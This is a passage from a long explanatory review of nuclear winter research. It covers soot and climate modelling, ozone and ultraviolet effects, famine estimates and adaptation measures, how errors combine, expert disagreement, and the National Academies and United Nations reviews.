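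Simulations of the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs show less cooling. In *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, 200 Tg of soot cooled the globe by only 2 to 3 degrees, and 20 Tg by half a degree at most. These simulations model a different event with a different set-up, so they are only a loose check on the nuclear war models. In the companion paper *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, it took 500 Tg to cut sunlight by 50 to 60 percent, while 150 Tg cut it by 60 to 70 percent in the nuclear war models. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how much light each tonne of soot blocks and how much of the soot stays up, before the climate responds.

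All these models are also being used far outside the conditions they were built for. Mills and colleagues had to shorten the time step in WACCM4 from 30 minutes to 10 to cope with the heat in the stratosphere. The shorter step made the simulated Earth too cloudy and may have led them to underestimate the cooling. In *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions*, a newer version of the model became unstable with more than 500 Tg of dust.

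### Height, season, particle size and organic matter

Robock and colleagues expected that if the soot started lower, the 150 Tg war would be more like the 50 Tg one, and that if it started higher, the 50 Tg war would be more like the 150 Tg one. Rain in the first days has an effect similar to a lower start. Robock and colleagues assumed that fresh soot repels water, so almost none of it rained out at first. In WACCM4, the soot could wash out immediately, and 28 percent of the 5 Tg did.

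Mills and colleagues simulated the small war in both January and May and got much the same climate. But soot needs sunlight to rise, and Russia lacks the strong January sunshine of India and Pakistan. Both 150 Tg simulations began in mid-May, close to the best time of year for self-lofting in the north, so a large war in December might cool the climate less than they suggest.

The effect of particle size depends on particle shape. Tripling the particles' radius in ModelE cut the removal time for 150 Tg of soot from 4.6 years to 4. Coupe and colleagues used a more realistic shape, loose branching clusters of tiny spheres, which fall more slowly than solid balls of the same weight. But the clusters grew so large that the removal time fell to 3.5 years. Growth also made the particles better at scattering light, so the first years were no milder even though the soot was removed sooner.

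Smoke from a burning city would also contain organic matter, which all the simulations in the table leave out or treat crudely. It could increase or reduce the cooling. A coating of it on the soot can act as a lens and raise the absorption of sunlight by about half. The coating also makes the particles bigger, and when Francesco Pausata and colleagues mixed organic matter with the soot in a 2016 simulation of a regional war, the soot fell out sooner. However, their model had a low ceiling, which may have kept the smoke from rising as high as it should. Coupe and colleagues left organic matter out because they assumed it would soon oxidise in the stratosphere. If it lasts longer, the removal times in the table are probably too long.

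### Ozone and ultraviolet light

The soot that cools the ground also heats the stratosphere. In the Mills simulation, even 5 Tg of soot made the stratosphere more than 30 degrees warmer on average for five years, and heat speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. Air rising into the stratosphere in the tropics normally passes through a layer so cold that most of its moisture freezes out. Once that layer warmed, up to four times as much water vapour reached the lower stratosphere, where sunlight splits it into fragments that also destroy ozone.

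Ozone absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, the ultraviolet light that causes most sunburn. Mills and colleagues found that the world would have 20 to 25 percent less ozone from the second to the fifth year after the war. In June, the UV index would reach 12 to 21 over the most populous parts of North America and southern Europe. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme. Someone who burns in 10 minutes at an index of 10 would burn in a little over 6 minutes at 16.

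Charles Bardeen and colleagues revisited the question in 2021 with the same model and updated particle sizes. Their results for a 5 Tg war were similar, with ozone falling by about 25 percent and recovering in about 12 years. In a 150 Tg war, ozone loss peaked at about 75 percent, but soot shaded the ground for several years, and UV-B fell by about 90 percent within six months. As the soot cleared, the depleted ozone layer let more UV-B through. By the eighth and ninth years, UV-B was about 40 percent above normal, and the UV index in the tropics exceeded 35.

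The newest work accounts for chlorine and bromine, which destroy ozone and are released when materials common in cities burn. The Future of Life Institute's page for a grant to the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon, *Halogen-catalyzed reactions on smoke destroy the ozone layer after regional nuclear war*, lists plastics, flame retardants and home insulation among the sources. Yook and Solomon (2025), in *Nuclear War In a World Brimming With Plastic*, added both elements to the 5 Tg war, with smoke that was a 70:30 mix of black and organic carbon. They also allowed hydrochloric acid to dissolve in the organic part of the particles. Global ozone loss rose to about 40 percent and Arctic loss to more than 80 percent, which Yook, Solomon and Stone (2026), in *Wintertime Stratospheric Circulation Response to Smoke Injection from a Regional Nuclear Conflict*, call an Arctic ozone hole. The extra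 loss depends on how much chlorine and bromine the fires would release and how much the fires' own rain would remove, since hydrochloric acid also dissolves readily in water.

Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, turned both sets of simulations into sunburns and cancers. In the worst years, people with fair to light brown skin would burn in less than 15 minutes across most of the world. Over the century after a 5 Tg war, skin cancer would kill about 21,000 more people than otherwise according to the Bardeen simulation, and about 75,000 more according to the one with chlorine and bromine. The higher figure is about 1 percent of the deaths that skin cancer would cause over a century at its present rate of about 72,000 a year. After a 150 Tg war there would be about 16,000 fewer such deaths, because the dark years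 outweigh the bright ones. (These totals leave out deaths from the war and from famine, and assume that nobody stays indoors or covers up more than before.)

Some of the gap between 21,000 and 75,000 comes from the newer model having less UV-B in a normal year, not from plastics. UV-B peaks at about 0.68 watts per square metre in both simulations, but in the newer model that is a rise of 55 percent instead of 20. Xu and colleagues calculate the extra deaths from the percentage rise.

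The extra ultraviolet light could do more harm by reducing the food supply than by causing skin cancer. In one field experiment, more UV-B during early growth cut grain yields by 12 to 20 percent. Only one directly relevant simulation was found of UV's effect on living things after a nuclear war, and it covers ocean plankton.

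## How many people would starve?

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and nine colleagues, including Robock and Toon, published the fullest estimate so far of famine after a nuclear war. For six cases, with 5 to 150 Tg of soot, they worked out country by country how many people would have no food by the end of the second year. They used soot figures that Toon's group had already published, so the doubts about how well a modern city would burn apply to every death toll below.

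### From weather to harvests

The weather data came from the climate model WACCM4. In its simulations, cropland cooled at peak by an average of 1.5 degrees in the 5 Tg case and almost 15 degrees in the 150 Tg case. Xia and colleagues put the changed temperature, rain and sunlight into a model of maize, rice, soybeans, spring wheat and grass. This model lets planting dates shift with temperature but keeps today's crops in today's fields. It leaves out ultraviolet light, killing frosts and the loss of pollinating insects, and it assumes that irrigation water never runs short. A second model covered sea fishing.

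With 5 Tg of soot, the four crops yield 7 percent fewer calories on average over the first five years, a bigger shortfall than any since global records began in 1961. With 47 Tg the loss reaches 50 percent, and with 150 Tg it is about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. Fish catches fall less, but wild sea fish supply only about half a percent of the world's food calories.

Other crop models give similar losses. In 2020 Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues ran six of them on the 5 Tg war and found that calories from the same four crops would fall by 12 percent (± 4) in the worst year, so Xia's model may slightly underestimate the losses. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, used another model and six crops, and found worst-year losses of 23 percent at 16 Tg, 53 percent at 47 Tg and 85 percent at 150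 Tg.

Nobody had tested staple crops under simulated nuclear winter until 2026, when Blouin, Abrams and colleagues grew them in chambers set to the light and temperature of an extreme case (*Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*). In the tropical chamber, at 18 to 20°C, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60 percent of the world average, and canola and potatoes also grew well. In the temperate chamber, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, while wheat in a brighter control chamber stayed upright. The researchers could still pick 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would recover much less from a flattened field. The yields are only a first indication, because the experiment used just six pots of tropical wheat and one pot each of tropical canola and potatoes. The collapse is more worrying. No existing crop model includes this kind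 of failure, which suggests that the models may overestimate wheat yields in cool countries.

### From harvests to deaths

Xia and colleagues started with each country's food supply in 2010. The world average was 2,855 kilocalories per person per day, of which households wasted about a fifth. They assumed that harvests of every other crop, from potatoes to fruit, would fall to the same degree as those of the four they had simulated. In their model, meat and milk production fell in line with the supply of grass and feed.

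They then stopped all international trade in food, on the grounds that exporting countries would keep what they had. For each kind of food,

food without trade = food normally available × (home production ÷ home supply)

If trade stops, a country that imports half its wheat loses that half, while an exporter keeps the grain it used to sell. By the same method, the 2010 harvests would have supported only 94.8 percent of people if trade had stopped that year, even with no soot. The remaining 5.2 percent is about 350 million people, more than the 255 million left without food after the 5 Tg war. The war figure can be lower because it assumes people eat some of the grain normally fed to animals. So the toll of the smallest war depends at least as much on the halt in trade as on the cold.

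The researchers modeled several responses to the shortage of feed. Farmers might keep their animals as before, give them up after the first year, or divert half of the feed grain to people and raise fewer animals on the rest. The researchers based the published death tolls on the last of these, which saves the most lives, and assumed that people eat all the stored food in the first year.

Finally, a rule turns calories into deaths. Xia and colleagues took 1,911 kilocalories a day as enough to keep an underweight person alive and working:

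share of a country's people who live = calories per person per day ÷ 1,911, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a country with the average diet loses 60 percent of its food. Its supply after waste falls from about 2,280 kilocalories per person a day to about 910. Under the rule, 48 percent of the people get a full ration, and the other 52 percent get nothing and are all counted as dead by the end of the second year.

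No government would hand out food like that, but in a severe famine the rule underestimates deaths. If everyone in this country received an equal 910 kilocalories a day, less than a body uses at rest, nearly everyone would eventually die. In a mild famine, the rule probably overestimates deaths. Under the rule, a country with 90 percent of the food it needs loses a tenth of its people, but with fair rationing most of that tenth would lose weight and survive, at least for a while.

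The 2010 population of the countries covered was 6.7 billion. The percentages below are shares of that number.

| Soot (Tg) | Killed directly by the explosions | Share | Without food at the end of year 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 million | 0.4% | 255 million | 3.8% |
| 16 | 52 million | 0.8% | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 97 million | 1.4% | 1,426 million | 21% |
| 37 | 127 million | 1.9% | 2,081 million | 31% |
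| 47 | 164 million | 2.4% | 2,512 million | 37% |
| 150 | 360 million | 5.4% | 5,341 million | 80% |
| 150, with no household waste | 360 million | 5.4% | 5,081 million | 76% |

In every case, famine kills 9 to 18 times as many people as the explosions. Including deaths from fallout would not change this ratio much, since fallout would kill about a tenth as many people as the explosions, according to CISAC's announcement of Toon's lecture.

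Adding the two death columns for the largest war would count the people killed by the bombs twice. If the world's farms can feed 1.4 billion of the original 6.7 billion people, the other 5.3 billion will die, including those killed by the bombs. The paper does not subtract the bomb deaths from the starvation figure or account for the farm work that the dead would have done. For today's larger population, the percentages are a better guide than the absolute numbers, because both harvests and the number of people to feed have grown since 2010.

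### Which countries would starve

The cooling is strongest in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, so the countries that go hungry are not always the ones that fight the war. The table shows the change from 2010 in the food calories available in the second year after a war, if trade has stopped and people eat half of the grain normally fed to animals. The 5, 27 and 37 Tg cases are all for wars between India and Pakistan.

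| | 5 Tg | 27 Tg | 37 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | −1% | +3% | −5% |
| Pakistan | −1% | +22% | −12% |
| France | +59% | +28% | +16% |
| United Kingdom | +31% | −27% | −51% |
| United States | +71% | −33% | −60% |
| China | −2% | −60% | −75% |
| Russia | +25% | −81% | −88% |
| North Korea | −13% | −91% | −99% |
| World | +14% | −17% | −28% |

After the 27 Tg war between India and Pakistan, both countries have slightly more food than before, while Russia, which took no part, has lost four fifths of its supply. The figures for India and Pakistan are far too optimistic as forecasts, because they include only the effects of soot and not ruined cities, broken roads and contaminated fields. But the losses in China and Russia do not depend on that damage.

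The increases come from eating animal feed and keeping exports at home. Americans normally feed huge amounts of maize and soybeans to livestock, so they start with a lot to spare. The results for neighbouring France and Britain differ by 67 percentage points at 37 Tg, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the result for any one country. The crop model also uses spring wheat to represent winter wheat, which has to survive colder months.

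In the 150 Tg case, the United States, Russia, China, France and North Korea each lose 99 percent or more of their food. Britain loses 94 percent, Pakistan 84 and India 65. Most countries could keep less than a quarter of their people alive. Australia is the main exception, because wheat provides nearly half its calories once trade stops, and the simulated wheat there does well or declines only slightly. New Zealand would also suffer less than most. Both would probably receive large numbers of refugees, whom the calculation leaves out. If Australian wheat fell over in the dim light, as wheat did in the temperate growth chamber, Australia would lose much of its advantage.

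Fields in many African and Middle Eastern countries may cool less, but these countries are still in danger because they depend on imported grain. The big exporters are among the places where harvests would fail worst.

### What would bring the toll down

Xia and colleagues calculated that the world could still produce enough food to keep everyone alive with up to 47 Tg of soot, if the food were shared equally. At 5 Tg, there would be enough even if people kept feeding animals and wasting food as usual. Halving household waste would be enough at 16 Tg, and ending it would be enough at 27 Tg. At 47 Tg, everyone could live if people also ate all the grain now grown for animals. The 2.5 billion deaths in the table for that war therefore come largely from wasted food, animal feed and closed borders, which people could in principle change. Equal sharing among eight billion people is unrealistic,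 though, since more than 700 million were undernourished in 2020, when the world had plenty of food.

At 150 Tg, sharing food is not enough. Most of the work on that case comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organisation that studies how to feed people if farming fails. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (2024), Rivers, Hinge and colleagues calculated month by month what share of people could have 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst part of the 150 Tg winter. They took their crop losses from Xia's paper, so they tested how people could respond to those losses, not whether the losses were estimated correctly.

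With no trade and no adaptation they got 15 percent, close to the 19 percent that Xia's method gives under similar assumptions. They then added measures one on top of another:

| Measures in place | Needs met without food trade | Needs met with food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and feed and biofuel crops go to people within a year | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing, with people fed before animals from the start | 51% | 69% |
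| Also resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

Rationing means saving stored grain and preserved meat for the coldest years instead of eating them in the first year. It is the most plausible measure on the list, because governments have done something similar before. Britain rationed food and controlled prices during the Second World War, and the diet of its poorest people improved. Cutting off animal feed at once would be harder. Rivers and colleagues thought farmers might have no financial reason to do it in the first 6 to 12 months, so governments would need laws ready in advance.

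Resilient foods are ones that depend less on today's climate. ALLFED lists cold-tolerant crops moved to the tropics, seaweed, crops grown in simple plastic greenhouses, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. Without trade they add 17 percentage points, and with trade they add 40, which is enough in theory to feed everybody.

The seaweed farms would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times what factories made per day in 2016. The greenhouses would cover 190 million hectares, nearly the area of Mexico. Nigeria stores so little food that many people there would starve in the first six months, before most of the new food arrived. Rivers and colleagues call their results a best case and an upper limit on the number of survivors. They also assume that somebody spends $30 million to $300 million on research and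 pilot plants before the war.

Moving crops looks like the most promising of these measures. Rivers and colleagues expected it to raise the harvest in the coldest year from 11 percent of normal to 17 percent. Blouin's team found a larger gain in its 2025 simulations, where relocation about doubled food production at 150 Tg. Their best plan was to grow more rice and maize in the milder cases and to make a wholesale switch to hardy crops such as rapeseed in the severe one. Wheat, canola and potatoes grew well in the tropical chamber, which is consistent with that switch. But doubling a harvest that has fallen by 85 percent brings it to only 30 percent of normal, and the team concluded that relocation would not prevent widespread famine.

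Farmers could also clear new land. *Expansion of Cropland Area During an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenario* (Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) estimates that converting shrubland and young forest could meet 9 to 34 percent of the world's calorie needs within a year, without clearing old-growth forest.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) gives a more optimistic estimate for the United States. It concludes that the country could probably build enough gas-fed protein plants to meet its needs before its food reserves ran out, even with no warning and at the worst point in the crop year. That estimate relies on American factories, pipelines and supply chains as they are now, so it may hold after a war between India and Pakistan, but it is hard to see who would build the plants if hundreds of warheads had hit American cities.

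### What would push it up

Modern harvests depend on fertiliser, pesticides, diesel and seed, and the models of Xia and Rivers mostly leave out the effect of losing them. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a submission to a United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war, cites a 2024 estimate that losing such supplies could cut production by up to 70 percent, partly on top of the losses from the cold. If a harvest already halved by the cold then fell by 70 percent, 15 percent of a normal harvest would remain. The two losses partly overlap, so the harvest would be larger than that, but a loss anywhere near this size would still exceed most of the differences between crop models.

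Farmers could run short of seed even where they have enough fertiliser. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (2025) simulated maize alone and found losses from 7 percent at 5 Tg to 80 percent at 150 Tg. Fast-ripening varieties would raise production by 10 percent over the recovery period if farmers could get the seed, which the paper proposes storing in regional kits. Ultraviolet light would reduce the maize harvest by up to another 7 percent. This damage would peak six to eight years after the war, when the cold was easing and people might expect better harvests.

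Trade could collapse without any government closing its borders. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes*, modelled world trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice after a 37 Tg war. Most countries lost between 50 and 100 percent of their imports, mainly because the leading exporters had so little left to sell. Governments that panicked and banned food exports would make this worse, as several did in 2007 and 2008, 2020 and 2022, when the shortages were much smaller. Xia's assumption of no trade is therefore pessimistic, but probably closer to what would happen than the free flow of food in ALLFED's best case.

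The number of people who starve would also depend on whether food could reach them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems far from the explosions, just when governments needed them most. Deeper frost in the ground could burst water mains across much of the Northern Hemisphere, according to research that Jehn cites. Nobody has quantified the effects of riots, hoarding or the failure of a state and included them in a death toll. Rivers and colleagues leave out all of these.

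### Rodriguez's higher range

In 2019, Rodriguez estimated that about 31 Tg of smoke from a war between the United States and Russia would starve 5.5 billion people, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 7.5 billion, or 36 to 96 percent of humanity. Xia's table implies far fewer deaths. A straight line between its 27 and 37 Tg cases gives about 25 percent of humanity at 31 Tg, below the bottom of Rodriguez's range.

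Most of the gap comes from how each estimate gets from smoke to deaths. Even the ends of Rodriguez's smoke range, 14 and 68 Tg, give only 12 and 46 percent when read off Xia's table in the same way. Without a model of each country's food supply, Rodriguez drew an S-shaped curve by judgement through the few death tolls that other researchers had suggested, and called this part of the work "extremely speculative". At the low end, a 2013 report by the physician Ira Helfand put up to 2 billion people at risk from a limited nuclear war, mostly by counting those who were already short of food or might become so. At the high end, earlier work suggested that 50 Tg or more would make farming nearly impossible and starve most people. Xia and colleagues later put the tolls at 255 million for 5 Tg and 37 percent of humanity for 47 Tg, so the old curve was too high at both ends.

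Xia's figures are better founded, but 25 percent may be too low for the war Rodriguez considered. Xia's 27 and 37 Tg cases are wars in South Asia that leave American and Russian farms, ports and fertiliser plants intact. A war between the United States and Russia that produced as much soot would wreck many of them, and both countries are among the world's largest grain exporters.

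## How wide is the uncertainty, and why do experts disagree?

For the same 31 Tg of smoke, Rodriguez's central estimate of deaths is almost three times as high as the one Xia's table implies, and nobody is sure how much smoke there would be. The US Congress called for an independent review of the subject in its defence act for 2021, and the National Academies published it on June 25, 2025. The Academies' committee gave no death toll and did not estimate how much any of the four war scenarios it proposed would cool the Earth.

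### The National Academies' review

The committee first used classified information to examine how computer models estimate the particles that explosions and fires would give off. It then reviewed the open research on each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society. It ran no models of its own, and Congress had excluded radioactive fallout from its task.

The committee meant its four wars, which range from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, as shared starting points for modellers. All four would take place in the Northern Hemisphere and could happen in any season. The exchanges would last days to weeks, probably with pauses after the first weapons. The committee expected military planners to choose more targets outside cities than inside them. This differs greatly from the wars behind the usual soot figures of 5 to 150 Tg, in which the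 soot comes from weapons that burn cities.

| Step | What scientists know fairly well | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and targets | Arsenals are far smaller than in the 1980s | How many warheads a country would use, where and when |
| Fires and smoke | How much vegetation there is to burn | The fuel in cities, how rubble burns, how much black carbon comes off |
| Rise of the smoke | Intense fires can send smoke to the edge of the stratosphere | How much heat a city fire gives off over time, how much smoke rain removes |
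| Climate | Land cools quickly and the sea slowly | The properties of the particles, the effect on clouds, and the ocean's response, which comes from a single model |
| Ecosystems | Growing seasons shorten in cold regions | The effects of sudden cooling, since most research is on slow warming |
| Society | Food, trade, health and finance depend on one another | How people would behave, and when systems would break down |

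The National Academies called the ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust", unlike knowledge of the fires at the start of the chain of events and of human behaviour at the end. They also noted that governments most need answers where the uncertainty is largest.

To estimate a death toll, the committee would have had to pick figures for the fuel in a city, the height of the smoke, how governments would share food, and other inputs. It found too little data and too few tested models to support such choices. Its members did say at the launch webinar that larger exchanges, but only those, were likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere for global effects, and that the outcome of smaller ones was "context dependent", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. The committee was thus less alarmed about a small war than the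 university groups have been, and more alarmed about a large one than the weapons laboratories usually are.

### Physics, choices and models

Most published ranges mix together three kinds of uncertainty: unknown physics, unknown human choices and differences between models.

The physical uncertainties include how much soot a burning apartment block gives off and how much of it the fire's own rain washes out. Researchers can reduce these uncertainties with measurements, for example by burning furnished concrete rooms and weighing the soot.

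Some of the uncertainty is about choices people have not yet made, which nobody can measure. Officers might strike cities that their war plan was meant to spare. After a war, the outcome would also depend on how people use and share the food that is left. With the same soot, weather and harvests, the number of people without food after Xia's 47 Tg war could range from zero to 2.5 billion. A single error bar across that range would not show that governments could influence where the outcome falls.

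Models can also produce different results from identical inputs, as ModelE and WACCM4 did for how long 150 Tg of soot would stay in the atmosphere. Some of the difference comes from unknown physics, such as how particles grow, and some from how each group built its model. Similar results from different models are only partly reassuring, because the models may all leave out the same thing. Most have left out the organic matter in smoke.

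To separate these sources of error, the National Academies recommended coordinated model comparisons, which climate scientists have long used for other questions. Different groups run their models with the same inputs, so any difference in the results must come from the models. Fire researchers would first estimate the lowest and highest plausible values for the amount of soot and the height it reaches. Climate modellers would then run cases covering that range, and crop modellers would do the same with the resulting weather. The committee also wanted each climate model run many times with different particle properties, to see which conclusions hold in every version.

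This would show which step causes most of the spread, but it would not reveal an error that all the models share. To find such errors, the committee asked for measurements of real fires and better maps of what cities contain. It did not rank its recommendations, and it called the length of the list "daunting".

### Why a spread of results is not a probability range

The published figures of 5 to 150 Tg describe different wars, so they don't imply that the truth is probably somewhere in the middle. Many studies use 5 Tg because the first modern papers did and later researchers wanted comparable results, so the number of studies using that amount doesn't show how likely it is.

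The studies also share inputs. Xu and colleagues took their ultraviolet figures from two earlier sets of simulations, which had used soot amounts from still earlier papers. If those amounts are too high, the estimates of cooling, lost ozone, failed crops and hunger based on them are all wrong. Suppose nine papers use the same estimate of the fuel in a city and a tenth uses a new measurement. Averaging the ten gives the shared estimate nine times the weight of the measurement, although each is only one piece of evidence.

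The field is also small. Scouras and colleagues counted eleven comprehensive studies in the eight years after TTAPS, written by just over 25 researchers. They worried that the only people competent to review a new paper may come from the same small group as its authors. Although Scouras and colleagues are all physicists with doctorates, they found the papers hard to compare because some describe the war in detail while others start from an assumed amount of smoke. Key assumptions are also sometimes buried in earlier work, which made comparison harder.

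The published results may cover too narrow or too wide a range. To get a probability range, someone has to estimate how likely different values of each input are and whether errors in the inputs tend to be correlated. Rodriguez did this for smoke. The inputs were partly guesses, but readers can see them and substitute their own.

### How errors combine

The soot formula multiplies five terms, from the area burned to the share of soot that escapes early rain. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the true value of each term lies between half and twice its estimate.

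If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they partly cancel. Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of how many there are. (This assumes that each error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.) The combined uncertainty is therefore

2^√5 = 2^2.24 ≈ 4.7

If all five estimates are wrong by a factor of 2 in the same direction, nothing cancels:

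2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

For an estimate of 5 Tg, an uncertainty of a factor of 4.7 gives a range of about 1 to 24 Tg, and a factor of 32 gives 0.16 to 160 Tg. If the five errors are independent, the chance that all of them are at least a factor of 2 in the same direction is less than one in a million.

Real errors are often somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between each pair of errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always move together, then

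combined factor = 2^√(5 + 20r)

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 raises the factor from 4.7 to 8.

Some errors in the soot chain push in the same direction. If a city has more fuel per square metre than expected, a firestorm is more likely, so more of the fuel burns and the smoke rises further above the rain. Other errors offset each other, as when a smaller fire still burns the crowded middle of a city. Scouras and colleagues also note that very intense fires tend to make less smoke and set off more rain, although the smoke is richer in soot. Treating the errors as independent therefore fits the amount of soot better than assuming everything goes wrong at once, but 4.7 is probably too low. A figure between 5 and 10 seems reasonable, though nobody has measured the correlations.

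A factor of 32 is more likely to come from an analyst's choices than from chance. The TTAPS calculation for 100 megatons combined several assumptions that all added smoke, while the Los Alamos simulation combined several that all kept the smoke low. When several assumptions push a result in the same direction, it is probably some distance from the middle of the range.

The calculation also gives the width of a range but cannot show whether its centre is right. Toon's group said its assumptions about burning and early rain give upper limits, so the true value is more likely to be below the group's estimates than above.

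The height the smoke reaches affects cooling differently from the five terms in the formula. In the Livermore simulations, the same war left the global climate unchanged with a light fuel load and cooled the surface with a heavy one, so the smoke must begin to reach the stratosphere at some load in between. A small war may therefore be better described by two outcomes, little cooling or roughly the published amount, than by a smooth range with the most likely value in the middle.

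Uncertainty about soot makes the death toll uncertain too. If the soot from the 27 Tg war between India and Pakistan is uncertain by a factor of 4.7 in either direction, it could range from about 6 to 127 Tg. Linear interpolation between the cases in Xia's table then gives 4 to 70 percent of humanity without food, though the upper part of that range is less likely for the reasons just given. This range is for one set of targets, one climate model and one assumption about trade, and it doesn't account for how likely the war is.

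### Weapons laboratories and universities

Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly find that a nuclear war would have severe effects on the climate, while those at the American weapons laboratories mostly find smaller effects. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), Ross, a doctoral candidate in history at Georgetown University, argues that institutional interests help explain the difference.

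The argument starts from what Robock and Toon call "self-assured destruction". If smoke from an enemy's burning cities would ruin the attacker's harvests, even a perfectly successful first strike would be a disaster for the country that launched it. That weakens the case for weapons designed to strike first. Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons, so according to Ross they have a material interest in keeping that case strong. Ross adds that their scientists do not collaborate with the university groups, who learn about the laboratories' work from talks and published papers.

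Ross also quotes Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos. In 2023 a member of the National Academies' committee asked Dubey how smoke particles settle out of the air. Dubey answered briefly, then turned to national security and told the committee that scientists needed to be "very even handed". Ross objects that being even-handed means reporting what the evidence supports, even if that is severe cooling, rather than preferring moderate estimates whatever the evidence shows.

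That objection is right in principle, but one digression at a meeting is weak evidence of bias at a whole laboratory. Livermore's record also fits the argument badly. Its scientists warned of large effects in 1983, and their 2020 study found more cooling than Los Alamos had, although the cooling didn't last as long as Mills and colleagues had found. Ross says that criticism of the civilian scientists is not always dubious.

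Critics can make the same kind of charge against the university groups. Scouras and colleagues note that several of the groups' scientific papers end with calls for disarmament. Robock and colleagues wrote that only disarmament would completely remove the danger, and Mills and colleagues wrote of an urgent need to eliminate nuclear weapons. A Swiss government task force on disarmament and a Swedish group of physicians against nuclear weapons each funded a university study, while the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories funded both of the laboratories' studies. Scouras and colleagues found that people's views on nuclear winter are "highly correlated" with their views on nuclear weapons in general. Scouras and colleagues themselves believe that nothing can replace the threat of nuclear retaliation.

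Both sides have motives, so motives cannot show which is right. They may explain why a researcher chose an assumption, but testing it takes evidence. A survey of Karachi would show whether it has 50 or 250 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and weather records can show how dry the air usually is over a target. The two sides already get roughly the same cooling when they start with the same amount of soot at the same height. Toon and Robock also helped produce the COMBUST map, which gives some support to critics of their fuel figures. Knowing who paid for a study still helps in deciding which assumptions to check first.

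The National Academies recommended that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, bring experts together to write the war scenarios and to coordinate research on urban fuel. The agency has the money and the secret information. But anyone persuaded by Ross will distrust the results unless outside scientists can see and rerun the work.

### Why governments lost interest

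Strangely, nobody has surveyed the fuel in most large cities, even though TTAPS was published more than forty years ago. Scouras and colleagues suggested four reasons why official interest faded.

The end of the Cold War made a large nuclear war seem unlikely, so governments moved their research money elsewhere. This explains the low funding in the 1990s better than the low funding since then, because India and Pakistan have enlarged their arsenals, North Korea has acquired one, and relations between the great powers have deteriorated.

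Officials also disliked the proposed remedies. Sagan and others wanted enormous cuts in weapons, which many in the Pentagon thought would weaken deterrence. Some officials thought nuclear winter would strengthen deterrence by making war even more terrible. But an American government that publicised the danger might look too afraid of the effects on the climate to use its own weapons. Scouras and colleagues think this may be why the United States says so little about nuclear winter.

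Officials had a respectable reason to set aside an inconvenient subject, because the scientific uncertainty was real. The public campaign around the 1983 paper also let them dismiss the findings as politics.

These are hypotheses, and Scouras and colleagues did not test them against each other. The decline in government attention is easier to document. In the mid-1980s Congress held several hearings and twice ordered the Pentagon to review the science, and federal agencies paid for much of the research. Scouras and colleagues found no hearings on the studies published since 2007, and much of the recent funding has come from foundations and disarmament groups. Some of today's uncertainty therefore comes from neglect.

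Scouras and colleagues recommend a large, open, government-funded research programme, but recognise that officials could use it as an excuse to wait. They also discuss food reserves and seed banks, which would be useful after other disasters too. A government could start on those without knowing how much smoke Mumbai would produce if it burned.

### The United Nations panel

The last United Nations study of the subject dates from 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up an independent panel to produce a new one. In the earlier committee vote, 144 countries supported the study and France, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed it, according to OHS Career's *UN seeks nuclear update*. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for it, Ross reports, and the United States abstained.

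The panel has a wider task than the National Academies had, because it covers radiation as well as climate, health, farming and the world economy. It is chaired by the physicist Ana María Cetto and is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025) describes three working groups: one on explosions, fires and climate, one on people, farming and ecosystems, and one on the knock-on effects for economies and governments. They are meant to establish where scientists agree and where more research is needed.

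In April 2026 the panel consulted governments, scientists and campaigners in New York. Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, told that meeting that the aim was not "to be alarmist or to sensationalize" (*Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*). UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, an entry in the UN calendar, listed panel sessions in Geneva from September 14 to 18. In November, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, an association of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, described the panel's work as still in progress.

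The panel will also have to deal with the charge of advocacy. Masao Tomonaga, a member who is a doctor and a survivor of the Nagasaki bomb, told reporters after the first meeting that the panel hoped to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. No published famine estimate goes that far, and even in Xia's most severe case about a fifth of humanity would have food. His hopes need not determine what the 20 other members write, but critics will certainly quote him if the report is severe.

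The panel can commission its own studies, but its report is due in 2027, which leaves little time for new surveys of urban fuel or experiments on large fires. It is therefore more likely to describe the disagreement about smoke than to resolve it.

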